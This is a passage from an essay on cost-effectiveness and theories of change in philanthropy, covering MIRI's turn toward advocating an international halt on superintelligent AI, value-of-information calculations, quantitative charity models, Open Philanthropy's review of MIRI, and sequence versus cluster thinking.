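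At the same time, the public and policymakers were taking the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote in its 2024 strategy update that its main objective was now an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Public communication would support that aim, and alignment research would continue at a lower priority. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gives the same two reasons for the change: less hope of solving alignment in time and somewhat more hope of an agreement. MIRI then published a communications strategy that aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

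Bourgon thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to. This comparison ranks plans by their chance of success and leaves out cost. A plan that is half as likely to work but costs a quarter as much offers twice the chance of success per dollar.

Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, disagreed in a footnote to the update. She thought that over the longer term MIRI could contribute more through research, particularly technical work that would help governments write safety standards. She also expected that over the next one to three years, influencing decision-makers at AI companies would achieve more than regulation.

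A commenter on the update objected that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many of them from similar starting points. The objection has some merit. If each of 15 independent attempts had a 5 percent chance of success, all of them would fail 46 percent of the time, so the failures so far are weak evidence against another attempt. Attempts that share the same assumptions are even weaker evidence. Physicists, for example, spent decades looking for the ether, the medium they thought carried light, before Einstein showed that they didn't need it. But MIRI's decision depended on how much time was left, and the commenter believed a breakthrough within ten years was possible, which doesn't make it likely.

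MIRI now has a communications team and a governance team, and does little alignment research. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The governance team's research agenda centers on an "off switch" for AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances while letting people keep using today's safe applications.

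For 2026, MIRI (2025) planned to produce less new material and do more to help others raising the alarm. It also wanted to turn its general proposals into specific measures that a politician could introduce. Its median budget forecast was $8 million, including about $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, which includes most of the governance work. MIRI's updates from 2026 fit the plan and include a news and analysis channel called AI StopWatch and a memo on China's statements about international cooperation.

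MIRI still doesn't offer donors a cost per outcome. The employee in the 2025 discussion distinguished donors who want to buy a known product from those who will pay for a range of experiments, most of which fail, and said that the first kind should give MIRI less. There are enough donors of the second kind to fund MIRI. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that the campaign missed its $6 million target, but that an anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million.

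### Did MIRI revise its chain?

MIRI has changed its plan more readily than its critics suggest. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. Yudkowsky concluded that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI decided its original goal was dangerous and turned to alignment. When MIRI's leaders later lost confidence in a step in their plan, they first adapted their theory, then tried to replace the AI systems people were building, and finally tried to stop people building them.

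The critics have a stronger case about the belief behind all these plans, that aligning a very capable AI system is extremely hard. MIRI has held this belief through every change of method since 2003. Failed research and a new technology that its makers understand less well both fit it. That doesn't make the belief false, but MIRI could say more about what evidence would count against it.

MIRI also seems to have decided when a link had failed by asking whether its leaders still had hope, instead of setting a test in advance. For the 2017 programme, the test might have been whether a small system built on the new foundations could do something useful by a given date. Outsiders could have learned whether the system passed without seeing how it worked.

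The current plan has links that are easier to observe. MIRI says its meetings with policymakers have become more productive, and some members of Congress have told its staff that the book influenced their thinking. This is weak evidence of MIRI's own effect, because politicians are often polite to authors and the public would probably have become more worried about AI even without the book. MIRI wants to hire someone to measure which arguments and formats work, which could test whether its communication makes people more concerned. A different test is needed for whether concern leads to a treaty, such as whether legislators MIRI briefs are more likely to sponsor a bill than similar legislators it hasn't met.

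## Can research be given a cost per outcome?

MIRI doesn't give donors a cost per outcome for its research, but health researchers can sometimes calculate one before a study begins. They estimate the value of information, the expected gain from learning something before making a decision. A trial has value by this measure only if its result might change which treatment patients receive.

### Research that informs a decision

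Suppose a health service has to choose between two treatments for the same illness. Treatment A gives each patient 100 extra days of healthy life. Treatment B gives either 140 days or 40, with equal chance, so its expected value is 90 days. With no more research, the service should choose A. If it could find out which figure was right for B, it would choose B half the time and get 140 days, and choose A the other half and get 100. That averages 120 days, so perfect information is worth 20 days per patient:

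value of perfect information = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B]) = 120 − 100 = 20

Here E means the expected value, and max means the larger of the two outcomes.

Real trials are less reliable. If a trial has an 80 percent chance of giving the right answer about B, a good result raises B's expected value to 120 days and a bad one lowers it to 60. The service would switch to B after a good result and stay with A after a bad one, for an average of 110 days, so the trial is worth 10 days per patient. A trial with a 60 percent chance of being right would be worth nothing, because even a good result would raise B only to 100 days, the same as A.

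If the service will treat 10,000 patients, the more reliable trial is worth 100,000 days, or about 274 years, of healthy life. At a cost of $1 million, that is $3,650 per year of healthy life. If doctors would follow the result for only half of the patients, the cost per year doubles to $7,300. The calculation can therefore account for research that never reaches the people who should use it, which was the problem with the Kenyan farming programme.

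The value also depends on what the service believed before the trial.

| Chance that B gives 140 days | Best choice without research | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | A | 4 days |
| 50% | A | 20 days |
| 60% | Either | 24 days |
| 90% | B | 6 days |

Information is worth most when the choice is close. To estimate its value, an analyst needs a defined decision, a list of options and a prior for each option's value. GiveWell has all of these for its grants for malaria nets. In Ituri, the grant would still just meet GiveWell's funding bar if the malaria death rate were at the low end of the staff's range. Staff think there is about a one in four chance that the true rate is lower than that, so a perfect survey of child deaths would probably not change the decision.

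MIRI's early research met none of these conditions. Its researchers were trying to invent a way to align AI, so they had no list of finished designs to compare. Companies would decide whether to use a design, and they might never consider it. Nobody had a record of similar research to base a prior on. Analysts who wanted a number for MIRI had to estimate directly how much its research would change the future.

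### The Oxford Prioritisation Project

Between January and May 2017, a group of volunteers in Oxford tried to find the most effective way to give away £10,000. They built quantitative models of four organisations: MIRI, StrongMinds (which treats depression in Africa), Animal Charity Evaluators (which recommends animal charities) and 80,000 Hours (which gives careers advice to people who want to do good).

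In outline, the MIRI model multiplied the reduction in risk from an extra researcher by the value of the future, then divided the result by the researcher's cost. *Quant model for AI safety donations*, a forum discussion, gives that cost as $1.8 million over a career, with a range of $1 million to $3 million. The discussion *Expected value estimates we cautiously took literally* puts the size of the future at about 10¹⁷ person-years, but one commenter could find no justification for this figure. The model's average result was about 2 billion human-equivalent well-being-adjusted life years (HEWALYs) per $10,000, a unit meant to cover both people and animals.

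These figures imply a rough value for the missing input. If a person-year counts as one HEWALY, each researcher would have to lower the risk of losing the future by about four in a million. At that rate, even if only the 8 billion people alive today counted, MIRI would save a life for around $60, far less than GiveWell's $3,700 for nets. The estimate for MIRI therefore depends on a risk reduction that nobody had measured, as well as on the future being enormous.

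The group then combined each estimate with a prior, giving less weight to the more uncertain estimates. This cut MIRI's figure from about 2 billion to 181 HEWALYs per $10,000. 80,000 Hours had the highest of the four adjusted estimates at 1,038, about a hundred times the lowest.

A prior can have a large effect on the result. Suppose, for example, that the prior is centred on 100 units with a spread of one power of ten, and the estimate is a billion units with an error of five powers of ten. On a logarithmic scale, the estimate gets only a twenty-sixth of the weight, so the adjusted figure is about 190 units. Widening the prior's spread to two powers of ten raises the adjusted figure to about 920. In the Oxford model, a somewhat wider prior would have put MIRI ahead of 80,000 Hours, and the group had no principled way to choose the width.

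One reader objected that, because of the prior, the argument about the far future barely changed the model's estimate. The reader thought that someone who learns a charity might affect trillions of lives should suspect they have been looking in the wrong place. This is a reasonable complaint about a narrow prior, but a wide prior would let any large enough guess determine the result. The group therefore had to decide how much to trust such arguments before it could calculate anything.

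The person who built the MIRI model preferred qualitative evidence and would not have relied on the model to decide whether to donate to MIRI. The exercise still helped that person see why AI safety mattered. The group as a whole did use the adjusted results, and gave the £10,000 to 80,000 Hours.

The comparison with 80,000 Hours was uneven because it set a narrow, fairly countable benefit against a very broad and speculative one. According to a commenter, the 80,000 Hours model counted only new donations to Giving What We Can, using the organisation's own figures, and left out people who changed careers, including any who went into AI safety.

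The choice of organisations was less systematic than the models. Sittler and Jacob L explain in *Oxford Prioritisation Project Review* that they had planned for the whole team to choose the options with the highest expected impact. But four of the nine members dropped out, and the two leaders picked the shortlist themselves, based on hunches about impact and on which organisations would be interesting to model. They called the models "extremely speculative". The ranking could show only which of the four shortlisted organisations looked best.

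A commenter on the review pointed out that the two leaders had spent about 800 hours on the project, and could have earned £10,000 to donate in that time at £12.50 an hour. That comparison leaves out how much a good choice might be worth and what the leaders learned, which they thought accounted for between a quarter and three-quarters of the project's value. If the best option really was a hundred times as effective as the worst, giving it £10,000 would do as much good as giving the worst £1 million. The research was worth the time only if it made the better choice more likely, and the ranking is weak evidence that it did, because the ranking is so sensitive to the prior.

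The models did improve the group's discussions. Members made more progress once they had to say which input they would change. One six-hour session on the inputs may have been as useful as the project's first few weeks. Sittler and Jacob L advise similar groups to start building models on the first day.

### A spreadsheet for every cause

A year earlier, Dickens (2016) had tried a broader comparison in *A Complete Quantitative Model for Cause Selection* to decide where to give his own money. For each input, he entered a range that he was 80 percent confident contained the true value. His spreadsheet turned these into probability distributions and combined the result with a prior. He measured everything against the direct effects of GiveDirectly's cash transfers, which he set at 1.

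| Option | With his preferred priors | With every prior centred on 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Animal advocacy | 20,000 | 240 |
| AI safety research | 10,000 | 119 |
| Persuading AI researchers to care about animals | 100,000 | 1,376 |

Changing the priors cut the estimates for animal advocacy and AI safety research by a factor of more than 80, but left animal advocacy about twice as good as AI safety research. Their ranking was therefore steadier than their advantage over cash. Dickens found that the unadjusted estimate for AI safety was a hundred times higher than the one for animal advocacy, but more uncertain, so the prior reduced it by more.

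The ranking was less stable when he changed the model itself. An early version favoured AI safety over animal advocacy because it counted only good futures and left out some benefits of persuading people to care about animals. Correcting both problems reversed the order. Less than three weeks after publication, he reported that a simple arithmetic error had made the unadjusted estimate for the top option wrong by several powers of ten. After the correction, persuading AI researchers to care about animals looked slightly worse than AI safety research. As with the deworming spreadsheet, the mistake was not obvious from the result.

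The spreadsheet also implied that cash transfers do about 1,000 times as much good through their effects on the far future as they do directly. If someone accepts a figure like that but dismisses MIRI's as guesswork, MIRI's defenders can fairly ask for the same explanation that critics demand of MIRI: what steps lead to the far-future benefit, how likely each step is, and what difference the next dollar makes. This reply doesn't make MIRI's own estimate more reliable, and it applies only to people who claim that a charity benefits the far future. A donor who gives to AMF to prevent children's deaths this decade can cite trials as evidence, although Greaves would say that the donor has ignored most of the nets' effects.

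By 2025 he was choosing where to donate mostly by argument. He wanted a worldwide ban on developing superintelligent AI until someone proves it safe. He thought campaigning for a pause was a bad plan but less bad than any other he had heard of, and admitted he had no strong argument for this. He reviewed organisations one by one and decided to give $40,000 to PauseAI US, which runs protests and letter-writing campaigns, because it was doing important work that nobody else was doing.

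He also preferred MIRI's policy research to other groups' because MIRI uses backward mapping, asking which policies would prevent extinction and what must happen before governments can adopt them. His own cost-effectiveness analysis suggested that letter-writing campaigns were valuable, but he used it to support one step of the argument, not to rank every cause. This avoids putting a figure on the far future, but he supports his main judgement, that a pause is the best goal, with no calculation and little argument.

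### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, gave MIRI $500,000 "despite our strong reservations about MIRI's research". It had evaluated the research itself instead of modelling its effect on the future. MIRI supplied five recent papers and results it considered noteworthy. Four technical advisers and eight outside reviewers, seven of them computer science professors, examined the work between them. Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy staff member, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda and its relevance to safety.

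The review asked about two links in MIRI's theory of change:

- **Was the research making progress?** Reviewers generally found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, though one paper was a clear exception. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision.
- **Would the results make AI safer?** The advisers generally doubted that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

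The comparison with a graduate student is close to a unit of output, and someone could divide MIRI's spending by it to get a cost per unit. That figure would be unfair to MIRI, because the sample was chosen to favour newer staff and covered only part of MIRI's work. It would also measure the quantity of research without showing whether any of it was useful. The advisers' doubts about the research's relevance mattered more, and the later success of deep learning has strengthened those doubts.

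MIRI had predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed, whether or not it had made real progress, because they didn't have time for enough discussion. If that was right, their verdict was weak evidence about its progress. Suppose reviewers would be unimpressed by 90 percent of good research programmes of this kind and 95 percent of poor ones. A funder who initially gave the programme a 50 percent chance of being good should lower that only to 49 percent after an unfavourable review. But a funder can't accept this defence without limit, because a poor programme could use it just as well. MIRI needed to name another test that would distinguish good research from poor research.

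Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It still made a smaller grant, for several reasons. Its assessment might be wrong, and few people were clearly qualified to judge the work. Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic. MIRI might also attract more people to the field, add to the variety of approaches, and do better with its new research on machine learning.

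Other reasons concerned what MIRI had already done. It had helped to explain the alignment problem when few others were writing about it, and the advisers and staff broadly agreed that it deserved some support for this. MIRI's senior staff had also spent a lot of time on the review. A strict estimate of marginal effect would include finished work only where rewarding it encourages more of the same. None of the reasons explains why the grant should be $500,000 instead of $300,000 or $1 million.

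Open Philanthropy expected to stop renewing its support for MIRI after two or three years unless it saw a stronger case for the research. It made further general-support grants to MIRI in 2019 and 2020, but those grants don't show that anyone had found a cost per outcome.

A private donor reasoned similarly. *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year* argues that the field lacked solid research agendas and that MIRI might be well placed to develop them. The donor chose based on what the field seemed to lack most, but also listed alternatives that might be better, including Christiano's research, which there seemed to be no direct way to fund, and organisations that train new researchers. The choice would be easier to check if the donor had also said how much better MIRI's research would have to be than training new researchers to justify the donation.

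### Counting research years and viewers

An analyst can count a more immediate result of a grant instead of estimating its final outcome. Analysts comparing student programmes in AI safety in 2023 used the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY, which gives more weight to a year of better research.

Suppose a $200,000 course leads three students to become safety researchers who otherwise wouldn't have. If each works for ten years and does research half as valuable as the standard, the course produces 3 × 10 × 0.5, or 15 QARYs, at about $13,300 each. The organisers can check parts of this estimate by following former students and comparing them with applicants who narrowly missed a place. They can use the estimate to choose between two courses if they judge research quality consistently.

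The calculation doesn't estimate how much a QARY reduces the risk of extinction. If we count only people alive today, one QARY would have to lower that risk by about one in 2.2 billion for the course to match nets at $3,700 per life. A survey of former students could not show whether it does. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* lists randomised trials as one way to decide how cost-effective work on existential risk must be to deserve funding, but marks them "Impossible".

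QARYs can also distort choices within the field. They give no value to work by politicians, lobbyists or military leaders, as their developers acknowledge. By this measure, MIRI would have looked more productive when it was doing mathematics than it does now, when much of its work is public communication. If a treaty is the more promising route, that higher score would be a poor reason to prefer the mathematics.

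Estimates for AI safety videos in 2025 used minutes watched per dollar, adjusted for the audience and the message. These estimates, too, cover only the part of the chain that is easy to count. A video that costs $10,000 and is watched for a total of a million minutes gets 100 minutes per dollar, whether or not any viewer later contacts a politician.

| What the model counts | What it covers | What it leaves unpriced |
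|---|---|---|
| New donations through 80,000 Hours | Advice leads people to give | The effect of career changes |
| QARYs | A course leads to more research | Whether the research makes AI safer |
| Adjusted viewer minutes | A video gets people's attention | Whether attention changes policy |
| HEWALYs from MIRI's research | The whole chain, mostly by guesswork | Work that MIRI's funding displaces elsewhere |

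Costs can be uncertain too. *Quant model for AI safety donations* reports that 80,000 Hours used about $100,000 a year per worker. A 2018 survey of effective altruist organisations put the value of an average senior hire at $3 million over three years, or ten times as much per year. The first figure is close to what an employer pays, while the second is what the hire is worth to the employer, so dividing a benefit by the wrong one could change the answer tenfold.

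A funder who wants to compare a QARY with a viewer minute, or either with preventing a malaria death, needs an exchange rate. Rethink Priorities has been developing software to estimate cost-effectiveness in different cause areas. People can use a tool like this to see how their assumptions affect the comparison, but they still have to supply or accept a figure for the last link.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

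Owen Cotton-Barratt, an Oxford researcher who held a veto over the volunteers' £10,000 grant, worked on how to estimate the value of research when nobody knows how hard the problem is. Suppose the world has spent z dollars on a problem, and there is a probability p that someone will solve it before total spending reaches y dollars. If each doubling of spending is equally likely to be the one that succeeds, then:

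chance that the next dollar solves the problem ≈ p ÷ [z × ln(y ÷ z)]

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the world has spent $10 million, and there is a 50 percent chance of a solution by $1 billion. The next $1 million then has about a 1 percent chance of solving the problem. If the world had spent $100 million instead, the chance would be about 0.2 percent. The formula quantifies MIRI's preference for uncrowded problems, which its pass-or-fail filter didn't do.

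The result depends only weakly on the final cost. If the 50 percent chance applied to spending of $100 billion instead of $1 billion, the chance for the next $1 million would only halve. But the result is proportional to p, the hardest figure to estimate for research like MIRI's. If p is one in 10,000 instead of 50 percent, the result is 5,000 times smaller.

To get a cost per outcome, an analyst must still multiply the chance of success per dollar by the value of a solution. A funder comparing two programmes that would prevent the same catastrophe can skip that step and choose the one with the higher chance per dollar.

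The same reasoning affects which future to prepare for. If advanced AI arrives early, the world will have done less safety research by then, so an extra year of work should make more difference. Suppose total spending reaches $50 million in an early scenario and $5 billion in a late one, and the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the total. A dollar of useful work is then worth 100 times as much in the early scenario. Even if that scenario has only a 10 percent chance, work aimed at it has about eleven times the expected value of work aimed at the late one (0.1 × 100 = 10, against 0.9 × 1 = 0.9).

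Future of Life Institute's *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety* lists a recommended grant of $119,670 for Cotton-Barratt to study such choices. Its summary notes a bias in the other direction, since people find immediate questions easier to answer and may neglect long-term work. The Global Priorities Project proposed a model of what extra resources for AI safety would achieve for different kinds of AI and arrival dates. The proposal suggests that direct safety work is better if human-level AI comes soon, and that theory and field-building matter more if it comes late.

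This reasoning gives extra weight to an early arrival of transformative AI, which counts against MIRI's original agenda. Open Philanthropy's advisers thought the agenda would help least if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Donors could have counted this against the agenda in 2016 without knowing how many people might live in the future.

Extra work is worth most in the early scenario only if there is enough time for some of it to succeed. If a problem needs at least twenty years of research and AI arrives in ten, more money for the same research achieves nothing in that scenario. MIRI's change of plan in 2023 followed similar reasoning.

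## How can the two methods be combined?

When Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 despite its reservations, it weighed the reviewers' verdict, its advisers' opinions and MIRI's past work without combining them in one formula. Karnofsky had defended this way of deciding two years earlier, in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*. In sequence thinking, the funder uses a single model, breaking the decision into questions, making a best guess at each and accepting whatever follows. In cluster thinking, the funder weighs the conclusions from several models and limits how much an unreliable one can count.

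This distinction is separate from the one between cost-effectiveness analysis and theories of change. GiveWell's formula for nets is a single chain of guesses, and so was MIRI's argument for its research problems. A funder who replaces a spreadsheet with a theory of change is therefore still using sequence thinking if nothing else can affect the decision. Even using both methods may add little if they share an assumption. Both relied on the assumption that No Lean Season's loans would reach people who wouldn't otherwise travel, so neither could be used to correct the other.

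### Vaccines and space colonisation

Karnofsky imagined a choice between two charities. Charity A vaccinates children against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. Charity B does basic research to improve the odds that people eventually colonise space.

A sequence thinker estimates how many lives each charity saves per dollar, then discounts both estimates. They cut A's estimate by 50 percent for weak evidence and understated costs, then by another 50 percent for doubts about the organisation. They cut B's by 95 percent for speculation, then by 75 percent for doubts about the organisation, 80 percent because experts prefer A, and 95 percent because charities like A have a better record. Together, these discounts divide A's estimate by 4 and B's by 8,000. B still comes out ahead if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times A's, which is easy to reach when the estimate counts quadrillions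 of future lives.

A cluster thinker given the same facts counts A's estimate, which is good and fairly reliable, as a strong point in A's favour. B's estimate is higher but so uncertain that it adds only a little to the case for B. The quality of the organisations, expert opinion and past record all favour A, so the cluster thinker chooses A without deciding how much space colonisation is worth.

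The limit on each perspective depends on its robustness, meaning how likely its conclusion is to hold up given more information or a better model. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers. Strength is in powers of ten, so 6 means "a million times better".

| Perspective | Favours | Claimed strength | Limit | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness estimate | Space research | 6 | 1 | 1 |
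| Record of similar charities | Vaccines | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Expert opinion | Vaccines | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

Space research wins by 4.5 without the limits, but vaccines win by 0.5 once they are applied. If the first limit were 2 instead of 1, space research would win again, so the funder still has to make a difficult judgement about how much to trust the estimate. The Oxford volunteers' model of MIRI required the same judgement in choosing the width of the prior.

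### Why let several models decide?

Karnofsky's most convincing reason is that one bad input can make the result of a whole chain badly wrong. He cites the economist Robin Hanson's case for cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them. Hanson listed ten conditions and gave each a probability between 50 and 80 percent, which puts the overall probability between 0.1 and 11 percent. If one condition really had a probability of 1 in 100,000, the overall estimate would be at least 50,000 times too high. Leaving out an unlikely condition would cause a similar error.

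He also asks what a drunk person should do if they find an argument for jumping from a height persuasive. Giving the argument less weight doesn't help much, because the same impaired mind decides how much less. It is safer to have a rule that no such argument can override ordinary caution. Sober people make mistakes too, particularly when an argument justifies doing obvious harm now for a large benefit later.

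Another of Karnofsky's reasons is that he expects most of a donation's impact to come from effects nobody has thought of, and he thinks expert opinion often indicates whether those effects will be good or bad. He compares a donor in an unfamiliar field to an amateur stock trader, who should assume that other people have already noticed any apparent bargain. This comparison is weaker, because traders can make money by correcting a wrong price, but nobody earns a similar profit by finding a neglected charity.

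Karnofsky still thought the world needed more sequence thinking, because most people defer too much to convention. A single chain of reasoning can lead to a conclusion that experts and common sense would have ruled out at the start. He had at first resisted the argument that aid does more good in poor countries than in rich ones, because it looked like a naive chain of logic, but he changed his mind after learning how much research supported it. Chains are also easier to criticise, since other people can see each assumption. He thought GiveWell's cost-effectiveness analyses had probably been more useful for making staff clarify and debate their views than for showing which charities were better.

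He therefore recommended sequence thinking for finding and developing ideas and cluster thinking for the final choice. A funder following this advice would map backwards from a goal or build a cost model to find a promising option, then check whether evidence from outside the model also supports it.

### When the numbers really are different

Robert Wiblin, commenting on the post, objected that the limits leave out real differences in scale. Suppose a funder believes that the solar system is all there is, and gives a space charity 5 out of 5 for potential impact but still prefers a charity that helps people today. Astronomers then discover 100 billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each, so there is 10²² times as much to colonise. The space charity's score can't go above 5, so the funder's decision stays the same. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinking fails less often than sequence thinking,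 but that it fails where the stakes are highest.

Karnofsky replied that ignoring the discovery could be quite rational. This is defensible if the doubt is about whether the charity affects space colonisation at all, since a larger universe doesn't make its research more relevant. It is harder to defend if the charity's effect is well established and only the size of the payoff was uncertain.

Beckstead raised a similar problem with scoring charities on several criteria. Suppose an opera charity and a vaccination charity each get marks out of 5.

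| Criterion | Opera | Vaccination |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the programme | 1 | 5 |
| Quality of the organisation | 5 | 3 |
| Room for more funding | 5 | 3 |
| Monitoring | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 16 | 14 |

Opera scores higher on these invented marks, though hardly anyone trying to save lives would agree. If the first criterion is given triple weight, the vaccination charity wins 24 to 18. Karnofsky answered that he didn't intend certainty to be the only thing that counts. In his view, an extremely uncertain argument should matter only a little, a moderately certain one can matter a lot, and a highly certain one can be overwhelming. Under that rule the vaccination charity should win easily, because the evidence that vaccines save lives is strong.

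Having many reasons also makes it easier to rationalise. Beckstead worried that someone with ten arguments who loses one will point to the other nine. He suggested rechecking the rest whenever one fails. Karnofsky admitted that he often can't tell whether he is making a considered judgement based on many perspectives or rationalising.

### What forecasting can show

Karnofsky also argued that cluster thinking resembles the way successful forecasters work. He quoted Nate Silver, who wrote that a good deal of evidence favours group forecasts over individual ones, and that the best forecasters imitate a group by consulting several kinds of information. The passage gives no figures, so it doesn't show how much combining helps. Arithmetic does show when it should help:

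squared error of the average forecast = average squared error − variance of the forecasts

If the right answer is 100 and two people forecast 80 and 130, their average of 105 is off by 5, while the individual forecasts are off by 20 and 30. The squared errors of the two forecasts average 650. Subtracting the variance of the forecasts, 625, leaves 25, which is the squared error of their average. Because variance can't be negative, the squared error of the average forecast is never larger than the average squared error of the individual forecasts. But if the two forecasts are 120 and 170, their average is off by 45, which is worse than the better forecast's error of 20 and the same as the average of the two errors.

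The benefit of averaging forecasts depends on the forecasters making different mistakes. If ten forecasts have independent errors of equal size, averaging them cuts the typical error by 68 percent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten forecasts cuts the error by only 26 percent, and averaging an unlimited number would cut it by only 29 percent. Two cost-effectiveness models of the same charity usually share data, so a funder would probably gain more by adding a different kind of evidence than by building a third model.

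The combined forecast also depends on the averaging method. The plain average of Carlsmith's 5 percent and Soares's 77 percent is 41 percent, while the geometric mean of the odds gives about 30 percent. Cotton-Barratt pointed out in the comments that when two confident models disagree this much, the truth probably isn't in the middle. One model is probably badly wrong, so the funder should go back and look for the mistake.

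Forecasters can also break an estimate into parts, as both a cost model and a granular theory of change do. This helps if they know the parts much better than the whole. Suppose a direct guess is typically wrong by a factor of 10. If an analyst instead multiplies five inputs, each typically wrong by a factor of 2, the total is wrong by a factor of about 4.7 when the errors are independent. If each input is typically wrong by a factor of 3, the total is wrong by a factor of about 12, slightly worse than the direct guess. If five errors of a factor of 2 all point the same way, which optimism about a favourite project can easily cause, the total is wrong by a factor of 32.

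Election forecasters find out within months how accurate they were, so they can learn which models deserve more weight, but someone estimating the value of space colonisation never gets that feedback. Cotton-Barratt noted that people often have data on parts of a causal model but none on the whole, because nobody has measured the final outcome. The success of forecasters therefore supports using several models for the early links in a plan, such as whether a government will pass a law, but it gives much weaker support to any particular way of weighing arguments about the distant future.

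### GiveWell's checks on its own model

GiveWell ranks programmes by its best guess of their cost-effectiveness, then considers questions that its cost-effectiveness model leaves out: whether trusted experts like the programme, whether the theory of change is believable, and whether the organisation will do a good job. GiveWell set out this policy in December 2023, and its 2026 grant pages still give a best guess with a range around it.

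Noah Haber, who won a prize in GiveWell's contest for criticism of its work, wanted GiveWell to rank programmes by a pessimistic figure, such as the 20th percentile from a simulation. This would protect it from programmes that look good only because their estimates are noisy. GiveWell replied that it already shrinks the inputs to its model. For example, it cuts the measured effect of deworming on adult income by 87 percent. Haber's rule would therefore penalise uncertain programmes twice. GiveWell also pointed out that a simulation can't reveal a benefit or harm that the model leaves out. Both replies are reasonable, though GiveWell concedes that it can't observe the true values and so can't prove that its adjustments are better.

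Sometimes two programmes seem equally promising to staff, but the model estimates one at 20 times the benchmark and the other at 10. GiveWell's policy is to find which inputs cause the gap and ask whether the differences in those inputs are believable. Staff shouldn't just lower the 20 to 15, because that would hide the reason for the change.

Insecticide resistance shows why this matters. To account for it, GiveWell's model reduced the estimated effect of nets by 59 percent in Chad but by only 14 percent in neighbouring Nigeria. These figures came from averaging laboratory tests on mosquitoes, and in many countries the results ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Suppose a campaign in Nigeria scores 10 times the benchmark, and one in Chad differs only in resistance, so it scores 4.8. If GiveWell moved each country's resistance figure halfway towards the average of the two, Chad would score about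 6.1 and Nigeria about 8.7. If the bar for funding were 6 times the benchmark, noise in the tests could therefore affect whether families in Chad get nets.

Checking surprising results is sensible, but it can leave errors in the unsurprising ones. If staff look for errors only when a result conflicts with their intuition, the model's results will gradually move toward their intuitions, whether or not those are right. GiveWell could reduce this risk by also rechecking a few randomly chosen inputs that nobody had questioned.

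Changing the cost-effectiveness bar can change a funding decision without any new evidence about the programme. For example, a programme at 7 would pass if the bar were lowered from 8 to 6. GiveWell estimated that making this change in 2026 might lead to about $90 million of grants that year that it might not otherwise have made.

### Joint reviews, weighted scores and committees

Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE) applies both methods to the same programmes. It increasingly chooses which programmes to analyse based on what each charity would do with more money. Staff then weigh current cost-effectiveness, likely diminishing returns, the charity's strategy and some speculative estimates of future work.

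A charity's current cost-effectiveness can be a poor guide to what additional funding would achieve. The Humane League gave ACE a list of 24 ways it could expand, and ACE considered it impractical to model them all. The programmes ACE did analyse cost about $8 million, roughly twenty times ACE's recent grant to the charity. The top three expansions on the list would cost about $455,000, so modelling only those would have been more useful for judging the grant. ACE replies that charities change their plans, and that its recommendations also bring in money from other donors.

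Ambitious Impact teaches its researchers about theories of change first, then evidence reviews, weighted factor models and cost-effectiveness analysis. A weighted factor model is a scoring table with a weight for each criterion, like the one for the opera charity. This order lets researchers drop an idea with a broken link before spending weeks on a cost model. The guide also defines "likely" as 55 to 80 percent and "very likely" as 80 to 95 percent, so readers can tell whether two researchers who both call a link "likely" actually agree.

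Many public health systems leave the final judgement to a committee. In health technology assessment, analysts estimate the cost-effectiveness of a drug or other service, and the committee discusses that estimate alongside other evidence. It may consider who benefits, whether a treatment protects families from ruinous bills, and what patients say about it. Members try to reach a consensus, so a good cost-effectiveness estimate is important but doesn't guarantee approval. *Beyond Cost-Effectiveness* (2023), from the Center for Global Development, a think tank, compares this process with how effective altruists choose.

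CGD suggests that effective altruist funders try something similar, because they have no equally formal stage where independent people appraise the evidence. It also wants people in the countries concerned to have more say. These are good suggestions, particularly for moral weights, which no trial can settle. CGD's complaint that effective altruists tend to treat a programme as equally cost-effective everywhere is less fair to GiveWell, which estimates the cost-effectiveness of nets separately for each place. A weakness of committees is that manufacturers, who have an obvious interest in the result, also take part in the process.

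### Hits-based giving

Coefficient Giving accepts a higher risk of failure than GiveWell does. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that the organization, then called Open Philanthropy, would consider grants with more than a 90 percent chance of failing if the expected value was high enough. He called this approach "hits-based", because a few great successes would make up for many failures.

Karnofsky supported this view with cases from the history of philanthropy. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the farming research behind the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick funded early work on the contraceptive pill. He acknowledged that these examples may reflect survivorship bias, since people remember the successes and forget similar projects that failed.

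His rules for finding hits seem to contradict his case for cluster thinking. In 2014 he wanted expert opinion and past record to restrain a speculative argument. In 2016 he said that a funder looking for hits shouldn't require strong evidence, defer to experts or expect to justify every grant fully in writing. The two positions are compatible if the funder treats each grant as one of many bets. The 2014 post allowed for backing an idea that is probably wrong, if doing so tests and improves the idea and doesn't crowd out better bets. But outsiders find it harder to criticise a grant that the funder can't fully explain, so the funder loses one of the main advantages of sequence thinking.

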